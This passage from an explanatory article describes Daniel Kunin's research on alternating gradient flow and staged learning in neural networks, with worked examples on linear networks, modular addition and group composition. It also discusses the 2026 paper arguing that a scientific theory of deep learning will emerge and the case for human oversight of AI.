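where $\bar\theta_i$ is the weight vector rescaled to length 1. From an initial size $\alpha$, it takes a time proportional to $-\log\alpha$ to reach a length of 1. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the neuron has settled on its best direction long before it is large enough to affect the output.

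The jump time is the moment when the length reaches 1. It goes to infinity as $\alpha$ goes to zero, so Kunin and colleagues measure time in units of $-\log\alpha$. In these units, a neuron jumps when twice its utility, added up over time, reaches 1.

AGF alternates between two steps. In the first, the plateau, the active neurons stay fixed while the dormant ones change direction and accumulate utility until one of them becomes active. In the second, the drop, all the active neurons together reduce the loss until it stops falling. This changes the residual, and therefore the utilities of the neurons that are still dormant, and the first step begins again. The procedure ends when no dormant neurons remain or the loss has reached a local minimum.

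### A worked example

A diagonal linear network gives each input its own pair of weights, and each pair counts as one neuron. With two inputs,

$$f(x)=u_1v_1x_1+u_2v_2x_2$$

Let the target be $4x_1+x_2$, and let the inputs be uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12(4-u_1v_1)^2+\tfrac12(1-u_2v_2)^2$$

and it starts at $\tfrac12(16+1)=8.5$ when all the weights are close to zero.

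While both neurons are dormant, the first has utility $4u_1v_1$. For weights of length 1, $u_1v_1$ is at most $1/2$, so the utility settles at its maximum of 2. The neuron's total then grows at twice the utility, a rate of 4, and reaches 1 at time $1/4$. The second neuron's utility, $u_2v_2$, settles at $1/2$, so its total grows at a rate of 1 and reaches 1 only at time 1.

The first neuron therefore jumps at time $1/4$ and learns the coefficient 4, and the loss drops to 0.5. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, this doesn't change the second neuron's utility. By then the second neuron has accumulated a quarter of the amount required to jump. It continues at the same rate and jumps at time 1, and the loss drops to 0.

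These times are exact only in the limit. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ start at $\sqrt2\,\alpha$ and $v_1$ and $v_2$ at zero, with $\alpha=0.01$, gradient flow is halfway to the two coefficients at times 0.31 and 1.08. With $\alpha$ at one millionth, the times are 0.27 and 1.03. They approach the limit slowly because the error shrinks only logarithmically as $\alpha$ decreases.

When inputs are correlated, learning one coefficient changes the gradients for the others. An active coefficient can then shrink back to zero, go dormant and return later with the opposite sign, a possibility AGF accounts for.

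### From linear networks to modular addition

For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues prove that AGF and gradient flow converge to the same sequence of plateaus and jumps as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The proof relies on a 2023 theorem by Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion, who had already found that sequence for gradient flow. AGF adds generality, because the same two steps also recover known results for other networks. In fully connected linear networks, for example, it reproduces the one-pattern-at-a-time learning that earlier researchers had described, although the general formula for the jump times there is still a conjecture.

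The new application is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for the algorithms inside trained networks, had found that networks solve this task with Fourier features, representing numbers as waves and adding them as rotations around a circle. Their work had described the finished networks, but not the order in which the waves appear during training.

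Kunin and colleagues encode the number $a$ by taking a fixed list of $p$ numbers, the template, and shifting it cyclically by $a$ places. The network receives the shifted templates for $a$ and $b$ and must output the one for $a+b$ modulo $p$. Its hidden neurons square their input, which makes $\kappa=3$. A Fourier transform splits the template into waves, each with a coefficient $\hat{x}[\xi]$ for its frequency $\xi$. Kunin and colleagues prove that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when all its weights follow the wave with the largest coefficient. Once the network has learned that wave, the utility has the same form with that wave removed, so the network next learns the wave with the next-largest coefficient.

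In their experiment, $p$ was 20 and the template contained three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order. Learning each wave lowers the loss by $\lvert\hat{x}[\xi]\rvert^2/p$, so the loss plateaus at about 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before reaching zero. The formula gives only a lower bound on each jump time, because turning is no longer instantaneous on the rescaled clock when $\kappa=3$. The bound grows with the inverse cube of the coefficient, so halving a coefficient multiplies the minimum wait from the start of training by eight.

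The derivation also assumes that a whole group of neurons activates at once, although AGF activates them one at a time. It doesn't predict the order in the most familiar version of the task, where the template is a single 1 followed by zeros (a "one-hot" encoding), because all the coefficients then have the same size.

No one has yet proved in general that AGF matches gradient flow, and the framework covers only two-layer networks. In practice, many loss curves look smooth. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps, an idea that other researchers have used to explain why larger models improve predictably. This is plausible, but the AGF experiments don't test it.

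### Composing whole sequences

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) applied AGF to a much wider family of tasks. Marchetti and Kunin contributed equally, and Miolane was again a coauthor. A mathematical group is a set of reversible operations that can be performed one after another, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube or the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The network receives a sequence of $k$ operations and must output the single operation that has the same effect as the whole sequence. The simplest case is modular addition of two numbers. In some other groups, the order of operations matters. For example, rotating a triangle and then reflecting it can give a different result from reflecting it first.

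The role of waves now passes to the group's irreducible representations, which are its smallest building blocks when one writes the operations as matrices. For modular addition they are exactly the waves. The analysis covers two-layer networks with a polynomial activation of degree $k$ and vanishing initial weights. These networks learn one representation $\rho$ at a time (together with its complex conjugate), and the next is always the one with the largest value of

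$$\frac{\lVert\hat{x}[\rho]\rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

The numerator measures how strongly $\rho$ appears in the template, $n_\rho$ is the size of its matrices, and $C_\rho$ is 1 for real representations and 2 for complex ones. When the strengths are equal, the network therefore learns representations with smaller matrices first, and the effect is stronger for longer sequences. A real representation of size 2 has a score 1.4 times lower than a real one of size 1 for two operations, and about 23 times lower for ten. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda had proposed in 2023 that networks learn smaller representations first, but this was hard to confirm. Marchetti and colleagues point out that researchers had been studying two operations, where the effect is slight.

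Two layers turn out to be a very inefficient way to do this. The network has to multiply $k$ quantities together, but its neurons can only add quantities and apply a polynomial to the sum. For two quantities there is a familiar trick:

$$z_1z_2=\tfrac14\left[(z_1+z_2)^2-(z_1-z_2)^2\right]$$

The same trick for $k$ quantities uses all $2^k$ combinations of plus and minus signs. For addition modulo 11, the construction by Marchetti and colleagues needs 30 hidden neurons for two numbers and 28,160 for ten. They also prove that no construction can avoid exponential growth in general. In 2,205 training runs on modular addition, the width networks needed to fully learn the task grew in line with the formula. Some narrower networks still found good partial solutions.

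Depth removes the problem because composition is associative, so a network can combine the operations two at a time. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element after another, can keep a running result, so its width doesn't have to grow with the length of the sequence. A network with several layers can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and handle eight operations in three rounds. Marchetti and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist in both cases, but not that gradient descent finds them. A recurrent network they trained developed part of the predicted structure, with separate blocks of weights for separate representations, but there is still no theory like AGF for deep networks.

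In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues at Yale University study two operations with the one-hot encoding, the case where AGF gives no order for modular addition. They analyse how each neuron's direction changes early in training, while the network's outputs are still small, and hold the neuron's length fixed during this stage. For any finite group, they prove that from a random start each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation with probability one. When the order of operations doesn't matter, each neuron almost always settles on the representation that happens to be strongest in its initial weights, and across many neurons the choices spread evenly over all the nontrivial representations.

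## Berkeley and the case for a theory of deep learning, to December 2026

Kunin had started his postdoctoral post at UC Berkeley by January 2026, when Silverstein and colleagues listed him there on their transformer paper. He works in the Redwood Center, where theorists of artificial networks share space with neuroscientists. Part of his funding probably comes from Berkeley's Miller Institute for Basic Research in Science, which gives fellowships to recent PhDs. Marchetti and colleagues thank the institute for supporting their work on group composition, and the other grants they list are Swedish or go to named coauthors.

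One of Kunin's two hosts, Mike DeWeese, had already worked on AGF with him and Jamie Simon, whose physics PhD DeWeese supervised. The other, Peter Bartlett, comes from statistical learning theory, the study of how a method picks a good function out of a huge number of candidates from limited data.

### A week in the Berkshires

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve coauthors published *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Kunin told Imbue that nobody had set out to write it. Most of the group had just finished their PhDs at different universities, and Simon wanted to build a community among them. He brought them to the woods of the Berkshires, where they spent a week cooking and talking about research.

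Simon remembers filling whiteboards on about the third day. The list that became the core of the paper began as advice for newcomers: look for toy models, take limits, study your hyperparameters (the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the learning rate). The group then noticed that each piece of advice had some successes to support it, and recast the list as evidence. The list therefore collects the successes of methods the group already liked, which limits what it can prove. Kunin said in the interview that it leaves out researchers who take other approaches.

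Kunin summarised the paper as three claims: there will be a scientific theory of deep learning, pieces of it are already emerging, and it will take the form of a mechanics of the learning process. Simon and colleagues use "theory" to mean mathematics that predicts important statistics of training and of the network's internal representations, final weights and performance, without describing every weight. They call the project learning mechanics because training resembles motion under a force. The gradient pushes the weights until they settle where the loss is low, much as a physical system settles where its potential energy is low.

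### Five lines of evidence

Physicists learn a great deal from systems simple enough to solve exactly, such as a mass on a spring. Deep learning has such systems too, and Kunin places most of his own research here. His example is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. It can compute only what a single layer could, yet it learns differently. Suppose the data contain a pattern of strength $s$, and let $a$ be how much of it the network has learned. Under gradient flow, with uncorrelated inputs and two layers of equal size, the rates are

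$$\text{one layer: }\frac{da}{dt}=s-a\qquad\qquad\text{two layers: }\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

Starting near zero, a single layer reaches half the strength of every pattern at the same time, about 0.69. Two layers starting from $a=0.001$ reach the halfway point at time 1.04 for a pattern of strength 4 and at time 3.45 for a pattern of strength 1. Depth therefore makes the network learn strong patterns before weak ones.

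Limits are a second tool from physics, and Kunin thinks they may be the most important of the five, because theorists have used them to make their most precise statements about realistic networks. The main example is infinite width. If a network's output is the sum of contributions from $n$ hidden neurons, divided by $\sqrt n$, training can change the output by a fixed amount while each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt n$, since the $n$ small changes add up: $n\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=1$. At infinite width the individual weights stop moving, and learning is lazy. Dividing the sum by $n$ instead means each weight has to move by a fixed amount to have the same effect, so the features change and learning is rich.

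Simon and colleagues suspect that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that finding a general benefit of finite size that no other method can provide would refute it.

Other evidence comes from measurements showing that a large model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and the computation used to train it. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the computation would cut the loss by about 11 percent. These scaling laws hold well enough for companies to plan around them, but nobody can yet predict the exponents for realistic models from first principles. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists also discovered before they could explain them.

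Hyperparameters have turned out to be partly separable from the rest of training. The best-known case is the maximal update parameterization, or µP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed. Suppose a neuron adds up $n$ inputs of size about 1, and the optimizer changes each weight by about $\eta$ per step, as Adam does. The changes all push the sum the same way, so one step moves it by about $\eta n$. To keep that movement constant as the network gets wider, the learning rate has to fall as $1/n$. A rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes about 0.0003 at width 8,192. With this rule, and matching ones for the other layers and the initial weights, engineers can tune a small model with less compute and carry the settings over to a large one.

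The last line of evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Kunin's example is a pair of diffusion models, which turn random noise into images. Researchers trained them on different datasets, and once the models and datasets were large enough, both produced the same image from the same noise. If every network needed its own theory, he said, a science of them would be very difficult to build. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, pointed out in the interview that the datasets have to resemble each other for this to happen. Kunin cautioned that comparisons of networks' internal representations can mislead, because dissimilar things can look similar in high dimensions. Simon and colleagues likewise cite 2026 work in which the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

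These five lines support the second claim, that pieces of a theory exist, better than the first. The pieces don't yet fit together. The deep linear network has realistic dynamics but can learn only linear functions, while the lazy infinite-width network can learn nonlinear functions but never changes its features. Finding a solvable and somewhat general model that has realistic dynamics and can learn nonlinear functions is the first of the paper's ten open problems.

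### The physics and the biology of networks

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology. The paper gives a good reason why interpretability results are mostly qualitative: nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats given the pixels of a photograph. A third level, which the paper calls psychology, covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

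A theory of training could help interpretability researchers by showing when their assumptions hold. They often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal activity, that it sits in an identifiable part of the network, that it matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. The theory might also explain why a mechanism forms, as evolution explains why an organ exists.

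Kunin expects theory and interpretability to help each other. In the Imbue interview he said that both communities talk about features and circuits but can mean very different things by the words, and that shared definitions would have a large effect on interpretability. He was more critical of his fellow theorists, who he said get drawn to problems that suit their favourite mathematical tools and treat the data as an afterthought, although data is "probably the most important piece of this puzzle". Interpretability researchers have always started from the data, and he thinks theorists should try to explain what those researchers discover. He has done this himself with AGF, whose account of modular addition began with Fourier features that interpretability researchers had found.

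### Kunin's own views

Kunin attributes the lack of a theory so far to complexity rather than opacity, as the joint paper does. He is more definite about why deep learning works. He said training is "inherently biased towards simplicity", in that it finds meaningful signals in the data before less meaningful ones, and he believes this will be an essential part of the explanation. His work on learning in stages fits this view, but it shows an order of learning in small networks, and in AGF that order depends on how strongly a feature reduces the error. Whether the order matches any general notion of simplicity is another of the paper's open problems.

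He also said there is a general consensus that large language models learn "deep understandings of the world" and don't merely repeat correlations in their training text. He linked this to the matching diffusion images, which he thought a shared model of the world could explain. The experiment shows only that two networks learned nearly the same distribution of images, which they could do without understanding what the images depict.

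Kunin said a theory of deep learning would make the technology "potentially more safe", and he supported this with a comparison to bridges. An engineer designs a bridge directly and can use civil engineering to work out when it might fall. In machine learning, the engineer chooses the data, the architecture and the training settings, but the model comes out of a process she controls only indirectly. A theory connecting those choices to the finished model would let people think about the risks and design ways to reduce them.

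He was most specific about tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. He called this an important tool for debates about regulation and copyright infringement, and said that regulatory frameworks "will eventually be needed". Existing theory shows how such tracing could work in the simplest case. When a lazy network learns by least squares, its output after training is

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_i c_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

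where $f_0$ is the output before training, $x_i$ is the $i$-th training example, $K$ is the neural tangent kernel and $c_i$ is a coefficient that training determines. Each term is one example's contribution to the answer. Even here, removing an example would change the other coefficients, so a term does not say exactly what the model would have done without it. In rich learning the kernel itself changes along the way, and the accounting gets much harder.

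Simon went further on policy in the same interview, saying he was "quite confident" that some regulation of AI will be necessary and that he wanted a better vocabulary for it than counts of training tokens or arithmetic operations. He argued that people need a theory of their own unless they trust AI systems to police themselves. The joint paper, which Kunin signed, makes the same argument about oversight. It also says some form of regulation will likely be necessary and that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe.

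Kunin's own comments on policy amount to a few sentences. He takes no position in them or in the joint paper on human extinction, pausing AI development or any particular law. The setting was also friendly. The host, Kanjun Qiu, is chief executive of Imbue, where Simon is a research fellow. Imbue funds his work and paid for the Berkshires retreat. Qiu said it does so because it sees a theory of deep learning as a tool for the "democratization of power".

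### Tasks with known answers

Over the next year or so, Kunin plans to study artificial tasks for which he already knows the right features. These include the group composition tasks and tasks in which a network predicts the next symbol from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits symbols with known probabilities.

For example, someone tosses either a fair coin or one that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and swaps coins with probability 10 percent after each toss. The best possible predictor has to track only one number, the probability that the biased coin is being used. If that number starts at 0.5, one head raises it to 0.64, and allowing for a possible swap lowers it to 0.61. The chance of another head is then about 0.75. A researcher can look for this number inside the network and record when it appears during training.

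Marchetti and colleagues sketch a longer route towards language. All operations in a group are reversible, so the next step is to include irreversible ones, such as a reset that erases what came before. Formal grammars come after that, with rules that can nest inside one another like clauses in a sentence.

Kunin hopes that understanding how networks learn known features will carry over to tasks where nobody knows the features. When Qiu suggested that researchers should be able to predict the features, Kunin replied that the result might instead be an alternative algorithm that has to run on the data but reaches the same solution in a more interpretable way. AGF is an early version of such an algorithm.

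### Is the theory useful?

The paper's case that a theory would be useful is weaker than its case that one could exist. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in everyday practice, but they reply that "local theories" of small pieces already help. They point to scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, several optimizers and methods for tracing outputs to training data. Scaling laws are a doubtful example, since researchers found them by measurement and still can't derive the exponents. In the interview, Simon answered by widening the word "theory" to include the measurements that large companies make when they scale up their models. Theory is plainly useful under that definition, but mostly because of the measurements.

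Even µP, the best example, needs little theory. The argument about a sum of $n$ inputs gives the $1/n$ rule in a few lines, and an engineer could find the rule without it by tuning networks of several widths. Yang and Hu also show that every way of scaling that neither blows up nor dies out leads to either frozen features or changing ones, so engineers know there is no third option. But their mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and, by the paper's own account, does not fully explain why the settings transfer so well at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues also advise newcomers to value simplicity and insight over technical difficulty. By that standard the short derivation is a success, but it does little to justify the heavier mathematics.

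A more serious limit is that learning mechanics does not explain what a particular network has learned. An auditor could not use it to find out whether a language model has picked up a dangerous skill or a hidden goal. The paper largely accepts this. It describes a mechanics as too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and leaves those questions to interpretability and the study of behaviour. It argues that knowledge of basic objects helps other fields ask better questions, as knowledge of atoms did. That is reasonable, but it makes the benefit to safety indirect and dependent on interpretability researchers finding the results useful. Kunin's algebraic tasks are a partial exception. The theory can predict which features a network will learn from them because the researchers built the data and know its structure, but nobody has a comparable description of ordinary text.

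### Will AI get there first?

Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They argue that theory is already useful, that AI working in isolation is unlikely to suddenly solve the field, and that human oversight of AI requires a theory humans can follow.

The second reply is the weakest of the three. Simon and colleagues think that breakthroughs are more likely to come from human scientists who use AI or work with it, and that experts will stay involved. But AI systems can already prove difficult theorems, so the mathematics alone won't keep them involved.

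Deep learning theory involves deciding which quantities are worth proving theorems about, proving those theorems, and checking the mathematics against real networks. The need for more than proofs may slow automation, but probably not by much. The paper stresses that experiments on networks are inexpensive, quick and easy to repeat, which would also help an AI doing the research.

The reply about oversight is the strongest. A program that checks every logical step of a proof can establish that a theorem about neural networks is true, but it would be much less help to a regulator who had to judge whether a deployed model meets the theorem's assumptions.
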